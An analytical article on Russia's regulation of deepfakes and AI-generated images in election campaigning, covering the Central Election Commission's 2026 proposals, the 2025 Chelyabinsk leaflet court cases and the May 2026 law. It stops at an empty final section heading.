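# Russia's rules on deepfakes in elections: the Central Election Commission's 2026 proposals, the May 2026 law and the State Duma vote

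## Russian campaign law and the election commission before the AI rules

In February 2026 Ella Pamfilova, who chairs Russia's Central Election Commission (CEC), said the commission had prepared legislative proposals against deepfakes. These are images, videos and recordings that use artificial intelligence (AI) to make a person seem to do or say something they did not. Russia was due to elect a new State Duma, the lower house of parliament, in September 2026.

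Before the AI rules, Russian campaign law already forbade deceptive faked images. It also forbade nearly every picture of a person who was not a candidate, whether or not the picture misled anyone. The first Russian court case over an AI-made leaflet, in 2025, depended on this second ban.

### The commission and the parliament

The CEC runs national elections. It registers the parties' lists of candidates, supervises the commissions below it, hears complaints against them and certifies the result. It also decides practical matters such as how many days voting lasts. President Vladimir Putin issued a decree on 16 June calling the State Duma election for 20 September, and the next day the commission extended the voting to three days, 18 to 20 September, according to the Turkish outlet Harici's *What to know about Russia's upcoming State Duma elections?* (2026).

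The commission has 15 members, who serve for five years. The president, the State Duma and the Federation Council (the upper house) each appoint five, and the members elect the chair. Every region also has its own commission. The regional legislature appoints half its members, and the head of the region appoints the other half. The regional commissions do much of the daily work on campaign law, because parties and candidates in regional contests send them copies of their leaflets and videos, and rivals bring them complaints.

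Pamfilova has led the CEC since 2016. In spring 2026 a newly appointed commission elected her to a third term, which none of her predecessors had served. According to Pertsev (2026), in *Ella Pamfilova's Record*, 12 of the 15 members had kept their seats. So largely the same people drafted the deepfake proposals and went on to run the election.

The Central Election Commission (CEC) cannot introduce bills in parliament. The constitution reserves that right to the president, the government, the Federation Council and its members, State Duma deputies, regional legislatures and, on matters within their competence, the two highest courts. When the CEC "prepares proposals", one of these has to adopt them and introduce a bill. The State Duma then votes three times, first on the idea, then on the amendments and finally on the finished text. The Federation Council approves or rejects the result,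 and the president signs it or sends it back. The AI rules for the 2026 campaign went through this process, and Putin signed them on 2 May, as www1.ru's *Presidential Administration Names AI as Key Challenge During State Duma Elections* (2026) reported.

### What counts as a deepfake

Scholars disagree about whether a deepfake has to deceive. *"Ah, It Is Not Hard to Deceive Me…"* (Shomova 2025), a study of political deepfakes on the Russian-language internet, finds that some definitions rest on the technology, regardless of the maker's motives, while others treat deepfakes as a form of disinformation. Shomova prefers the technological definition and counts even openly artificial clips as political deepfakes if they carry a political message. Her example of an undisguised fake is a 2020 Christmas video by Britain's Channel 4, in which an artificial Queen Elizabeth II dances on a table.

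A rule against deceit and a rule against artificial faces cover different material, and Russian politics had produced examples of both before 2025. On 5 June 2023, radio and television stations in regions near the Ukrainian border broadcast an address in which a fake Putin declared martial law and a general mobilisation; the Kremlin blamed hackers. On 14 December 2023, at Putin's annual televised question session, a student from St Petersburg appeared on screen as an AI-made copy of the president, which nobody mistook for the real man, and asked him whether he had many doubles. In March 2024, after the massacre at the Crocus City Hall concert venue near Moscow, the Russian channel NTV aired a doctored video in which Oleksiy Danilov, then secretary of Ukraine's security council, seemed to confirm Ukrainian involvement.

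The method is often simple. Shomova describes a fake clip in which Vyacheslav Gladkov, then governor of the Belgorod region, announces Ukrainian language and history lessons for all the region's schools. Its makers took a real address from Gladkov's official Telegram channel and changed what he said. His stiff facial movements and flat, robotic intonation showed that the clip was fake.

Dialog Regions (2026), a Russian non-profit organisation that tracks false content online, found 24 deepfakes in 2023, 84 in 2024 and 627 in 2025, including 288 in the last three months of 2025. Part of the rise may come from closer searching, but a 26-fold increase in two years is hard to explain by that alone.

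### Campaign material before 2026

The main statute on campaigning is Russia's framework election law, Federal Law 67-FZ of 2002 on basic guarantees of electoral rights. According to Ershov's *Specifics of the Participation of Citizens in Election Campaigning* (2026), its predecessors of 1994 and 1997 regulated campaigning but had no separate rules on informing voters. The 2002 law separates the two and requires information about an election to be objective and accurate. It defines campaigning as activity during an election campaign that aims to make people vote for or against a candidate or list, or has that effect. Campaigners may be as partisan as they like, but they must meet a long list of formal requirements.

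The fullest guide to those duties is the Supreme Court of the Russian Federation's ruling No. 17 of 25 June 2024, *On Certain Questions Arising for Courts in Hearing Cases of Administrative Offences*. The court's plenum, the assembly of its judges, issues such rulings to tell lower courts how to apply existing statutes, and does not create offences. Under the rules set out in the ruling, a candidate or party must produce campaign material inside Russia and pay for it in advance from the official election fund. Printed and audiovisual items must name the maker and the customer and give the date and the number of copies. The commission must receive a copy and proof of payment before anyone distributes the material. It can therefore inspect a lawful leaflet before voters see it, but an anonymous clip on a messaging app bypasses this check.

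Article 48 of the framework law governs whose words and images campaign material may contain. Before 2026, a party could generally quote a person's remarks about a candidate or party if that person had agreed in writing and the party filed the agreement with the commission. It could not quote people whom the law bars from campaigning, such as officials speaking in the course of their duties. It also could not use the words or image of anyone who would still be under 18 on the last day of voting.

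Images fell under paragraph 9.1, which was much stricter. It let a party show the candidates it had nominated in that election, and it let a candidate show himself or herself. In both cases the candidate could appear among unnamed people, as in a crowd. Every other image of a natural person was unlawful, including images of the dead, and it made no difference whether the image was a photograph, a video, a painting or something made on a computer. Consent did not help. A party could quote a willing supporter on a leaflet but could not print the supporter's portrait. (In referendums, by contrast, written consent was enough for images too.)

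According to Ilinyh's *Election Campaigning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Constitutional Court has justified the rule on the grounds that campaigning must not manipulate voters or leave them with a distorted idea of a candidate. This reasoning applies well to a celebrity's face on a poster, which suggests support that the celebrity may never have given, but poorly to a supporter who agreed to pose. The May 2026 law has since made an exception for adult citizens who consent in writing, according to Business Magazine's *Russian Parliament Restricts Use of AI Avatars in Election Campaigns*.

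Paragraph 9.1 also left unclear whether its reference to images of "a natural person" included generated images of people who do not exist, which mattered once parties began to use image generators. In 2025 two courts reached opposite conclusions on this question in a dispute over a leaflet from the Chelyabinsk branch of the Communist Party of the Russian Federation (KPRF).

Paragraph 1.1 of Article 56 separately banned deception. In paragraph 20 of its ruling, the Supreme Court told judges to punish those who order or make campaign material with images, audio or video that are untrue, mislead voters and pass for authentic, including items "created with the help of computer technologies". The paragraph does not use the word "deepfake", but its description covered a video in which a cloned candidate confesses to taking bribes, made to turn voters away. Deceptive fakes in campaign material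 were therefore already unlawful and punishable almost two years before the AI rules of May 2026.

Ilinyh nonetheless finds that Russian law did not regulate AI in campaigning at all, which is fair in the sense that no provision was specific to AI. He also argues that the authorities cannot penalise a party that declares from the outset that AI made its picture. That seems right for the ban on deception, since such a picture does not pass for authentic. But the same paragraph 20 also lists breaches of paragraph 9.1, and labelling a picture as AI-made was no defence for a party that showed someone whose image was forbidden.

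### Penalties and their reach

Violating either ban is punishable by a fine under Article 5.12 of the Code of Administrative Offences, which covers unlawful campaign material. The Supreme Court reads the article broadly, so ordering material counts as making it, and distribution includes any act that makes it available to an indefinite group of people. Candidates, party officials, parties and hired contractors can be liable, as can a private person who campaigns without being asked or the owner of a public social-media page or messenger channel. Liability requires fault, so a postman who delivers illegal leaflets on an employer's orders commits no offence, though the employer may.

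Police officers, the communications regulator, prosecutors and authorised members of election commissions can open a case. A justice of the peace usually hears it, and must do so within five days of receiving the file. Appeals have the same time limit. The authorities have one year from the offence to impose a penalty. If the accused is a registered candidate, the court also needs a prosecutor's consent.

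This procedure is quick on paper, but it requires a defendant. Ilinyh points out that most uses of AI in campaigning go unnoticed, either because nobody can tell the material is fake or because nobody complains. He adds that Russia can restrict access to foreign platforms but cannot block it completely. He would require AI services to verify their users' identities so that investigators could trace a fake to its author.

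The other limit was that the rules covered only campaign material. The fake mobilisation speech of June 2023 frightened people without asking them to vote for or against anyone, so Article 5.12 would still have been a poor fit if the speech had gone out during an election campaign. Those most exposed to these rules were the registered parties and candidates who already complied with the rest of them by putting their names on their leaflets and sending copies to the commission.

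### Who could compete

By 2026 that group had become small. One reason is the status of "foreign agent", which the Justice Ministry gives to people and organisations it considers under foreign influence. In *Statement on the legal grounds for the non-recognition of the elections*, written for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, the opposition politician Lyubov Sobol (2026) says that the state assigns the status without substantiated reasons and that it bars holders from State Duma elections. She counted more than 1,100 people and organisations on the register in mid-February 2026, including a substantial part of the opposition and many independent journalists. Under the Supreme Court's ruling, a foreign agent also may not produce campaign material for anyone, and a party that quotes one must label the quotation.

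Sobol lists further barriers. Courts have declared the Anti-Corruption Foundation, created by the late opposition leader Alexei Navalny and his supporters, extremist and later terrorist, and prosecutors have outlawed other groups as "undesirable". Only registered parties, registered candidates and state-approved public chambers may send observers to polling stations. Sobol is a party to this conflict and was asking the assembly not to recognise the election. Stanislav Andreychuk, former co-chair of the independent election-monitoring movement Golos, gives a similar account in REM's *Electoral expert on preparations for Russia's 2026 State Duma elections* (2025). He says the number of candidates has fallen sharply since 2022 and real competition survives mainly in local races. He sees the prosecutions of Yabloko politicians as an attempt to keep the liberal party off the ballot, and says Boris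 Nadezhdin, whom the authorities refused to register for the 2024 presidential election, now faces repeated fines.

Andreychuk also describes how campaign law affected a party that remained in the race. Authorities in the city of Lipetsk seized 70,000 copies of a KPRF newspaper as illegal campaigning. The newspaper turned out to be lawful, but the party got the copies back after the campaign had ended.

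Views of the commission that applies this law differ just as widely. At the first meeting of its new line-up, Putin called competitive, democratic elections an irreplaceable constitutional tool and spoke of enemy interference in them. Pertsev, writing for the online journal Riddle, thinks Pamfilova took office as a moderate liberal who worked with independent observers, but gradually stopped working with them and became a loyal aide to Sergei Kiriyenko, the Kremlin official in charge of domestic politics. Her deputy, Nikolai Bulaev, is a former State Duma deputy from the ruling party, United Russia.

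## 2025: the commission's first warnings and the Chelyabinsk leaflet case

In July 2025, about two months before that year's regional elections, Pamfilova asked Russia's legislators to write rules for the use of AI in elections. She was speaking at "Territory of Meanings", a state-backed youth forum near Moscow. According to www1.ru's *AI and Elections*, she said that existing law did not account for the technology's risks, and that deepfakes and other AI-made fakes might spread during the coming campaign. *Artificial Intelligence and Elections Around the World* (2025), an article in a Russian electoral-law journal, quotes her as telling the forum that Russia still had no adequate legislation on the subject.

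Pamfilova was most concrete about the harm to trust in the results. She said AI could simulate violations and falsifications and so undermine the legitimacy of an election. This suggests a fake video of ballot stuffing more than one of a candidate confessing to a crime. She was sure the commission would cope, but she wanted "systemic legislation that goes far beyond the electoral processes".

She was right that there was a gap, though it was narrower than she implied. Article 56 of the framework law already prohibited deceptive fakes of candidates in campaign material. Article 5.12 would not normally cover a fake of ballot stuffing because, like the fake mobilisation speech of 2023, it is not an appeal for votes. Article 5.5 of the same code might. The Supreme Court said in its 2024 ruling that the duty to inform voters accurately also applies to online material, and that anyone who breaks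 the publication rules online during a campaign can be liable. It is doubtful that a judge would treat an anonymous clip as "informational material", and the police would first have to find whoever posted it.

Fake footage of fraud also harms honest observers. Phone recordings are one of the few ways to document real ballot stuffing, particularly in a country that limits who may send observers to polling stations. After a year of warning about fabricated videos, officials can more easily dismiss a genuine one, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. Pamfilova's warning was reasonable, since such fakes are easy to make, but the CEC certifies the results and so has its own interest in discrediting footage of fraud, real or fake.

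The commission planned to study the problems from the September voting and then propose protective measures. Pamfilova thought parliament could take up new rules in its autumn session, but the commission did not announce its proposals until the following February. By then Russian courts had ruled twice on AI in campaigning, in a case unrelated to falsified votes.

### The leaflet and the two courts

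Voters in Chelyabinsk, an industrial region in the Urals, elected all 60 members of their Legislative Assembly on 12–14 September 2025. During that campaign the KPRF's regional branch signed a contract for a leaflet showing people generated by a neural network. Ilinyh describes the result as a Soviet-style drawing. The party said from the start that AI had made it.

On 22 August the regional election commission declared the leaflet unlawful campaign material. It found two violations of Article 48. The leaflet showed natural persons, contrary to paragraph 9.1, which then allowed a party to picture only its own candidates. It also showed people under 18, contrary to paragraph 6.

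On 10 September, two days before voting began, the Chelyabinsk Regional Court ruled that the commission's decision was unlawful. The regional prosecutor's office, which might otherwise have pursued the KPRF, had supported the party in its opinion to the court.

On 8 October the Second Appellate Court of General Jurisdiction reversed the judgment and left the commission's decision in force. Voting had ended more than three weeks earlier, so the ruling came too late to affect the campaign. The party's victory in the lower court had also helped it little, since it left only a day or so to hand out leaflets.

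The leaflet probably did not change the result. United Russia won 54.5% of the vote and 28 of the 30 single-member constituencies, according to the Wikipedia article *2025 Chelyabinsk Oblast legislative election*, and the KPRF suffered a major defeat.

In his March 2026 article, Ilinyh mentions no further appeal. He thought the Supreme Court or even the Constitutional Court would probably have to give the final answer.

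### Whether an invented face is an image of a natural person

The regional court answered no, reasoning that only a specific individual, with a set of personal data, can take part in electoral relations. The ban therefore covers images of real people, whether adults or minors. The court found that the figures on the leaflet did not match any real person. It also found that the KPRF had shown that it wanted abstract, algorithmically generated figures and had not used photographs or other images of particular individuals.

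This reasoning mixes two tests, whether anybody could identify the person in the picture and whether the person exists. The wording of paragraph 9.1, as the Supreme Court restated it in 2024, supports the second much better than the first.

"Natural person" is a legal term for a human being, as opposed to an organisation, who holds rights and duties, which an invented face cannot do. The paragraph also extends the ban to images of the dead, which makes sense only for people who once lived. But the text does not require that a viewer be able to name the person. The law made an exception for a candidate shown among unnamed people, which would have been unnecessary if the ban did not cover unnamed people. A photograph of passers-by without a candidate was therefore unlawful even if no voter could name them. The regional court's reasoning would have been stronger if it had relied only on the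 fact that the people on the leaflet did not exist.

The appeal court could point to other words in the same paragraph that favour the commission. The ban applies to "any" natural person and expressly includes images made with computer technology. However, computer images appear in a list with photographs, videos and works of art, which concerns how a picture was made rather than whom it shows. The list makes clear that the ban covers a computer-made portrait of Putin, but it does not settle whether the ban covers a portrait of an invented person. The mention of works of art helps the appeal court slightly more, because painters have always invented faces and the paragraph makes no exception for them.

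According to Ilinyh, however, the appeal ruling relied mainly on the purpose of the ban. The judges cited the Constitutional Court's concern about manipulation and distorted ideas of candidates. They found that the leaflet did contain images of people, whom they described as attractive and drawn in a style familiar to many voters. Since those people were not the party's candidates, Article 48 forbade the images.

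It is hard to see which candidate the leaflet distorted. Unlike a celebrity, an invented worker has no reputation to lend a party. Good-looking figures in a familiar style may well make a party more appealing, but so may a pleasant landscape or a well-chosen typeface, and the law does not forbid those. Ilinyh mentions a 2025 ruling in which Indonesia's Constitutional Court barred candidates from using neural networks, on the grounds that they must not distort people's real appearance and that elections must be honest. The concern about distortion makes sense there, because a heavily altered portrait gives voters a false impression of a candidate, but the Chelyabinsk leaflet did not show any candidates.

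Ilinyh, criticising a bill that would have legalised AI-generated people, offers a better practical argument for the appeal court's result. Image generators can use photographs of candidates or private citizens without their knowledge, and the output may closely resemble them. The regional court dealt with this danger by considering what the KPRF had intended. That is possible in a lawsuit over one leaflet, but much less practical for a commission that has to check a whole campaign's leaflets in a few weeks and cannot tell by looking whether a face belongs to a real person. Under a flat ban, the commission does not have to determine this.

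Still, this is an argument for changing the text, which parliament was free to do. Ilinyh concludes that the appeal court read the law broadly, and he objects that when courts have to stretch a statute this way, they are interpreting the law instead of applying it. Under the 2025 wording, the regional court had the stronger argument.

The charge about minors raises a similar problem. An invented child has no date of birth, so the commission can only have judged by appearance. The Supreme Court explains this ban mainly as one on involving minors in campaigning, for example by having them call for votes, hand out leaflets or help make them, and nobody can involve a child who does not exist. But in the same ruling the court applies the ban to pictures of a candidate as a child. The candidate is an adult during the campaign, so the ban does not protect any present-day minor in that case, and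 the picture's content is what counts. This is closer to the commission's approach, although the child in a candidate's old photograph was real.

Drawings of politicians had caused campaign disputes long before image generators. In September 2016 a district commission in Moscow told Nikolai Lyaskin, a candidate for the opposition party PARNAS, to withdraw leaflets with cartoons of Putin, his ally Arkady Rotenberg and two ministers, according to The Moscow Times' *Opposition Campaign Leaflets Banned for Putin Cartoon* (2016). A rule in force since that April barred candidates from using the name or image of anyone who was not standing. Lyaskin said he had made the leaflets to test the rule, because a KPRF candidate in Krasnoyarsk had been able to campaign with a hand-drawn image of Stalin.

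By 2024 the ban expressly covered works of art and the dead, so the Stalin drawing would no longer have been allowed. But the 2016 disputes concerned recognisable individuals, Stalin and Putin, and gave no guidance on people who never existed. They suggest that commissions in different regions could treat similar drawings differently, and that candidates had reason to risk using them.

### Why a harmless leaflet mattered

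The party had disclosed its use of AI in the Chelyabinsk leaflet, the picture was a stylised drawing, and no real person seemed to say or do anything. The leaflet deceived nobody and was not a deepfake in the sense Pamfilova had warned about. Ilinyh distinguishes the case from what he calls the potential threat of neural networks, the mass production of fakes to mislead voters and run smear campaigns for or against a candidate.

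The case nonetheless became a reference point, partly because two courts had ruled in opposite ways within a month, just as parties were about to prepare for the 2026 State Duma election. The later ruling was the more restrictive. A cautious party now had to assume that any AI-generated human figure could make a leaflet unlawful, even a stylised worker or a face in the background, and even if it was labelled as AI-generated.

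Ilinyh suspects that without a neural network, the same leaflet would have attracted little attention and the courts would have seen a straightforward violation. A photograph of hired models would surely have been one, because the models are real people, but a hand-drawn poster of imaginary steelworkers is less obvious and raises the same question that divided the two courts. That question predates image generators, but they made it matter more because a party no longer needs to pay an illustrator to fill its leaflets with people who do not exist.

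A fine was still very unlikely. The party's openness about using AI was no defence against the charge of showing a forbidden image, but a court would also have had to find the party at fault, and a regional court and the regional prosecutor's office had both accepted its reading of the law. Ilinyh notes that there was no court practice yet on classifying such cases.

A bill already before the State Duma, No. 993193-8, would have allowed AI-generated images of natural persons in campaign material for State Duma elections and required special marks on everything made with neural networks. Ilinyh observes that the dispute over the KPRF leaflet would not have arisen under this bill, but he found it badly drafted. It covered only State Duma elections, although regional and local campaigns needed the same rules, and its permission was so broad that it could have allowed lookalikes of real people.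 The government gave the bill a negative opinion, and Ilinyh correctly expected that it would not pass in that form.

His own proposal combines labelling with advance notice to the election commission, limits on what parties may generate, and rules on how candidates may use AI with their own photographs and videos. Parties that broke the rules would face fines and could lose their registration. Such a scheme would have let the KPRF print its leaflet with a label. Legislators were more restrictive. Profile magazine's *Duma Committee Approves Ban on AI Images of People in Campaigning* reported that the State Duma's committee on legislation backed a ban on AI images of people in campaigning, with an exception for candidates. The May 2026 law extended the restriction to invented people.

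### The governor and the giant animals

Other AI content from the same elections led to no penalties. In Chuvashia, a republic on the Volga, videos circulated of the governor, Oleg Nikolaev, and members of his team walking out to music with unnaturally large animals behind them. Ilinyh cites them as an example of AI material that nobody bothers to challenge.

The videos probably didn't deceive viewers either, since few will have believed the animals were real. But in one respect they were closer to the purpose of paragraph 9.1 than the Chelyabinsk leaflet was, because they showed real, recognisable people. The paragraph made no exception for well-known colleagues who were not standing for election. If a commission had treated the videos as campaign material, it would have had to find out which members of the team were candidates and who had nominated them.

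It may have had no reason to do so. The campaign rules do not apply to material that only informs voters, and Ilinyh sees no restriction on using AI in such material, which he thinks might even raise turnout. A light-hearted video featuring a governor can be either campaigning or information, depending on its message about the election and whether it is meant to win votes for anyone.

The two cases show how much depended on whether somebody objected. A drawing of imaginary people could end up in an appeal court after it reached a commission and somebody objected, while a video with real people in it could pass without anyone examining it. People are least likely to object to a fake they cannot recognise, so enforcement is likely to be weakest against the most convincing fakes. Two cases from two regions cannot establish that the authorities punished the opposition and spared a governor, particularly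 as different commissions were responsible and the prosecutor in Chelyabinsk took the opposition's side.

### Warnings without figures

Pamfilova warned again on 14 September, the last day of voting, this time about cyberattacks. She said Russia's enemies were attacking the CEC's web resources to find weak points they could exploit in 2026, according to TASS's *Russia’s enemies 'probing vulnerabilities' ahead of parliamentary polls in 2026* (2025). She called these enemies smart, cynical and brash, and said the commission was preparing too. The state news agency's report does not give the number of attacks, name the attackers or mention deepfakes.

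In November the commission's secretary, Natalya Budarina, told a congress of election observers in Moscow that an information war against Russia intensifies during elections, according to www1.ru's *Increase in Deepfakes Before the 2026 State Duma Elections*. Her examples included the spread of deepfakes and "countless" distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. She expected more deepfakes on the eve of the State Duma vote and said commission members and public observers would need special training to deal with them.

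Budarina also complained of "bureaucratic terrorism", by which she meant people bombarding commissions with complaints about violations that had not occurred. Listing complaints alongside cyberattacks is debatable because a complaint, unlike a denial-of-service attack, is an ordinary and legitimate way to report a violation, and somebody has to examine it before calling it false. She did not say how many complaints the commissions had received or how many were unfounded.

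She also did not say how many deepfakes there had been. Ilinyh writes that the CEC had published no statistics on the use of neural networks in campaigning. Officials said they were monitoring for fakes and deepfakes, but by early 2026 they had not reported what they found. The commission's statements therefore do not establish how many deepfakes appeared in the 2025 regional elections or whether any affected voters.

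Dialog Regions still has the best available numbers. The steep rise it recorded in 2025 broadly supports Budarina's forecast, since a technology spreading so fast was likely to appear in the next campaign. The rise is weaker evidence of a link with elections, because nearly half of that year's deepfakes appeared after the September voting.

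## February to May 2026: from the commission's proposals to a signed law

Pamfilova had asked parliament for AI rules in July 2025, and in February 2026 she announced that the commission had prepared its own proposals. Narrative Radar, a website that publishes automated news summaries with investment commentary, describes them as measures against deepfakes in elections, meant to help lawmakers deal with the risks. Its summary does not quote Pamfilova, say who received the proposals or describe any of the proposed rules. It is unclear whether the commission published the text.

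This is a serious gap, because "proposals against deepfakes" could mean compulsory labels, higher fines for deceptive fakes, faster removal of clips from websites, or a wider ban on showing people at all, whether or not anyone was deceived. Pamfilova's public remarks were about deception. According to www1.ru, she called the use of neural networks in campaigning a "growing challenge" because deepfakes were becoming harder to tell from authentic recordings.

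Russian lawmakers were considering restrictions on AI in campaigns before the commission made its proposals. *Russian MPs to tackle deepfakes* (2024), a news article reproduced on a mirror site, reported in September 2024 that they were preparing a bill and that a senior lawmaker thought a complete ban on AI in campaigning might be necessary. By early 2026 the State Duma also had a bill before it that would have done nearly the opposite.

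### The bill to permit AI-generated people

Bill No. 993193-8 of 2025 would have allowed labelled AI-generated people in campaign material for State Duma elections. Ilinyh found it still pending at the end of January 2026. The government had given it a negative opinion, but he does not explain why or name the bill's sponsors. The opinion did not bind the deputies, but United Russia held a large majority and had little reason to pass a bill the government opposed.

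A practical argument for the bill was that parties want people on their posters, but paragraph 9.1 let them show almost nobody except their candidates. Ilinyh cites D. Yu. Voronin, a member of a territorial election commission, who asked whether campaigns could use AI to present a candidate attractively without infringing anyone's copyright. A leaflet with an AI-generated family harms nobody if the family does not exist and the leaflet says so. Ilinyh also points to European Union rules, due to take effect in 2027, that allow AI in campaigning if the distributor declares its use beforehand.

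Ilinyh criticised the bill for covering only State Duma elections, and this was probably a bigger defect than he suggests. The bill would have amended only the statute on those elections. Paragraph 9.1, which the appeal court in the Chelyabinsk case had read as forbidding invented people, is in the framework election law, and that law prevails when another election statute contradicts it. Unless parliament changed that paragraph too, a party could still have faced a court case over a correctly labelled leaflet, even in a State Duma election.

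His objection about lookalikes of real people is harder to answer, because a "made with AI" label does not help someone who finds a near-copy of their face on a leaflet. Ilinyh suggested that the CEC might write some of the detailed limits itself.

Labelling would have done little against deceptive fakes, since a person who forges a candidate's confession will not label it as fake. Labelling might even help the forger if voters come to assume that unlabelled videos are real. The bill makes more sense as a way to legalise harmless uses of AI, leaving deceptive ones to the existing ban in Article 56.

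The May 2026 law took the opposite approach to invented people. It is unclear whether the State Duma formally rejected the bill, its sponsors withdrew it, or it lapsed.

### Kabyshev's eight principles

Sergey Kabyshev proposed a much broader approach in *Managing the Inevitable* (2026). Kabyshev chairs the State Duma's committee on science and higher education and is a professor at the Kutafin Moscow State Law University. The CEC's training centre published the article in the first 2026 issue of its journal, *Grazhdanin. Vybory. Vlast* ("Citizen. Elections. Power"). The article was not a response to Pamfilova's February statement, since the *BRICS Law Journal* had accepted the English version, *Governing the inevitable* (2026), in November 2025.

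He offers eight principles for discussion. They concern AI in general, and only some bear directly on elections:

1. The state should lead. Russia should develop and protect the whole chain of AI technology, from basic research and training to hardware, data and markets. It should also create "filters of national identity" to keep algorithms in line with the country's traditional values.
2. Victims should have guaranteed protection. The law should treat the most advanced models as a "source of increased danger", a category in Russian civil law that also includes cars. The developer, operator and owner would probably share liability, and a special fund might pay compensation.
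3. A human being should take the final decision on socially important matters that affect a person's life, health or freedom.
4. AI should serve human autonomy, dignity and welfare. Systems should explain the main factors behind their results and show how uncertain they are. They should not use personal data to exploit people's cognitive biases covertly.
5. Citizens should have digital equality. Independent auditors should regularly check systems that make public decisions for bias, and the state should ban those that treat people differently in ways nobody can explain or correct.
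6. The law should protect dignity and private life, by banning mass psychological profiling for covert manipulation and limiting emotion recognition and social scoring.
7. Transparency should depend on risk. People affected by a high-risk system's decision should be able to get an explanation they can understand, and regulators should have access to its algorithms and data.
8. Regulation should be technologically neutral and look ahead. It should address the properties and risks of systems, because particular technologies soon become outdated, and should allow supervised trials of new ones.

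Kabyshev wants Russian models used in politics because, he argues, many existing models reproduce the values of the United States and Western Europe as if they were universal. The studies he cites do concern cultural bias in language models. But a state "filter" would also influence what voters read, and the officials responsible for it would answer to a government with its own interest in the election. Such a filter is hard to reconcile with his objection to covert manipulation unless voters can see how it works.

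Kabyshev is at least as worried about how political messages spread during elections as he is about deepfakes. Campaigners can use personal data to show an advertisement only to a small, selected audience, while an algorithm tests thousands of headlines and pictures to find the most effective. Networks of automated accounts can inflate a scandal or simulate public support. This exposes a weakness in Russian campaign law because, as Kabyshev notes, such activity can have the same effect as campaigning, but the authorities can hardly identify it as campaigning.

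Like Pamfilova, he expects distorted reports from polling stations, forged statements by candidates and compromising material, all nearly indistinguishable from real ones. He adds that campaigns could create entirely artificial candidates, or hyperrealistic copies of real politicians tailored to each audience.

His foreign example is China, which requires developers to register algorithms that influence public opinion or can mobilise society. Its 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms forbid providers to use them to create fake accounts and fake likes or to manipulate search results. These prohibitions could expose some of the covert campaigning that worries him. But the Chinese rules he describes also ban rumours and restrict content that stirs up scandals or dwells on misdeeds. In an election, such rules could easily suppress an accurate accusation against an official.

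Kabyshev's recommendations include labelling and archiving synthetic content, banning covert manipulation, improving voters' digital literacy, and auditing AI systems before their use in elections. He also wants a discussion about banning, and possibly criminalising, the malicious use of deepfakes, and cites relevant experience in South Korea, California and Texas. Limiting the ban to malicious use would make a deepfake's purpose part of the offence, so a party leaflet showing an openly artificial steelworker would not obviously break such a rule.

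The May 2026 law was much narrower than this programme but stricter on images, since it restricts whose face and voice may appear regardless of any intent to deceive. The committee on legislation was responsible for the AI amendments, and Kabyshev chaired a different committee, so his position in parliament does not show that he influenced the law.

### The committee, the vote and the signature

The committee on legislation approved the AI restrictions as part of a package that also dealt with automating elections, according to the magazine Profile. Its headline mentions an exception only for candidates. The law that the State Duma adopted on 21 April also included an exception for other adult citizens who had consented in writing. The deputies may have added it after the committee stage, or the headline may have left it out.

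Profile calls the package "amendments", which is also ambiguous. The word can mean changes to existing election laws or changes to a bill already before parliament. If Profile meant changes to a bill, the AI restrictions may not have been in it when deputies first approved it, and the committee could have added them later.

Business Magazine reported that the State Duma had passed the law "in the second and final reading". This is inexact because federal bills need three readings, but the State Duma often holds the third straight after the second and probably did so here. According to the magazine, the law aims to limit misuse of the technology, including deepfakes, and to make campaigns more transparent. The magazine did not give a bill number, sponsors or vote count, and it mentioned no objections. The KPRF had deputies in the chamber and an obvious reason to object after losing the Chelyabinsk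 case, but it is unclear how they voted.

A bill from Irkutsk Oblast in Siberia gives an idea of what else was in the federal package. The region's deputies approved it at first reading on 17 June, according to the Legislative Assembly's *О проекте закона Иркутской области № ПЗ-1666* (2026). The bill would amend the region's election laws, combining the new restrictions on images and voices with provisions for electronic records of polling-station results, a state system for registering voters, and election-fund accounts that parties can open remotely. It does not cite the federal amending law, and some items may come from other federal changes, but the combination closely matches Profile's description. The AI restrictions were probably a small part of a long technical package and may have received little separate debate.

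Putin signed the law on 2 May, 11 days after the State Duma adopted it. The constitution gives the Federation Council up to 14 days and the president another 14, so both acted fairly quickly. They had a practical reason to, since the president called the State Duma election about six weeks later and parties needed to know the rules before printing their leaflets.

Members of the upper house had concerns about AI that went beyond leaflets. Vladimir Dzhabarov, who heads the Federation Council's commission for the protection of state sovereignty, warned that hostile actors were looking for specialists in AI and in analysing publicly available information to interfere in elections, www1.ru reported. He gave no numbers in that report and did not identify the actors. Even if he was right, restricting campaign material was a weak response, because a foreign group posting anonymous videos can ignore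 the consent rules as easily as the older ban on deception.

The commission also began a new term during these months and re-elected Pamfilova as chair. Photo captions in BTA's *Russia Putin* (2026) identify her as head of the commission at its 1 April meeting in Moscow, which Putin attended. Most members kept their seats, so there is little reason to think the commission had abandoned its February proposals by the time of the vote.

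### Whether the law came from the commission's proposals

The timing suggests that the commission's proposals influenced the law. The commission announced them in February, and in April the State Duma adopted a law with the declared aim of curbing deepfakes. But deputies had already been working on AI in campaigning for more than a year, and Business Magazine's report on the adoption does not mention the commission. The commission also cannot introduce bills, so somebody else had to submit any proposal it made and could have changed it.

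The package's other contents make the commission's involvement more likely. The CEC is responsible for the state's automated election system, so deputies probably consulted it when they rewrote the rules on electronic records. It also helps apply the AI restrictions by approving the form on which parties document a person's consent under the Irkutsk bill. But its involvement in these areas does not necessarily mean that its officials wrote the restrictions on images.

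The wording of those restrictions suggests that they had more than one origin. The limits on reproducing a person's voice fit Pamfilova's concern about recordings, because cloned voices are common in deepfakes and the old paragraph 9.1 covered only images. The ban on "fictional" people, as the Irkutsk bill puts it, has much less to do with deepfakes. It resolves the question on which the two courts had disagreed over the KPRF's leaflet, in favour of the Chelyabinsk election commission. The CEC, which supervises that commission, had good reason to want the question settled, but so did any deputy who had followed the case.

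The consent rule is harder to connect with the February announcement. It relaxes the old ban by letting adults appear in campaign material if they consent, which would have been useful even without deepfakes. Parties gained most from the change. Election commissions had more paperwork to check, so they are a less obvious source of the idea, although they may have accepted it as reasonable.

The law also left out fake footage of violations at the polls, the danger Pamfilova had described most concretely. Such footage does not normally count as campaign material. Either the February proposals covered it and parliament dropped or postponed that part, or the commission had left out its chair's main example.

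The CEC probably contributed to the package, but there is no good evidence that its February proposals became the adopted text. The bill's explanatory note and the committee's tables of amendments, which list who proposed each change, would be much better evidence than the dates.

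## What the May 2026 law allows and forbids

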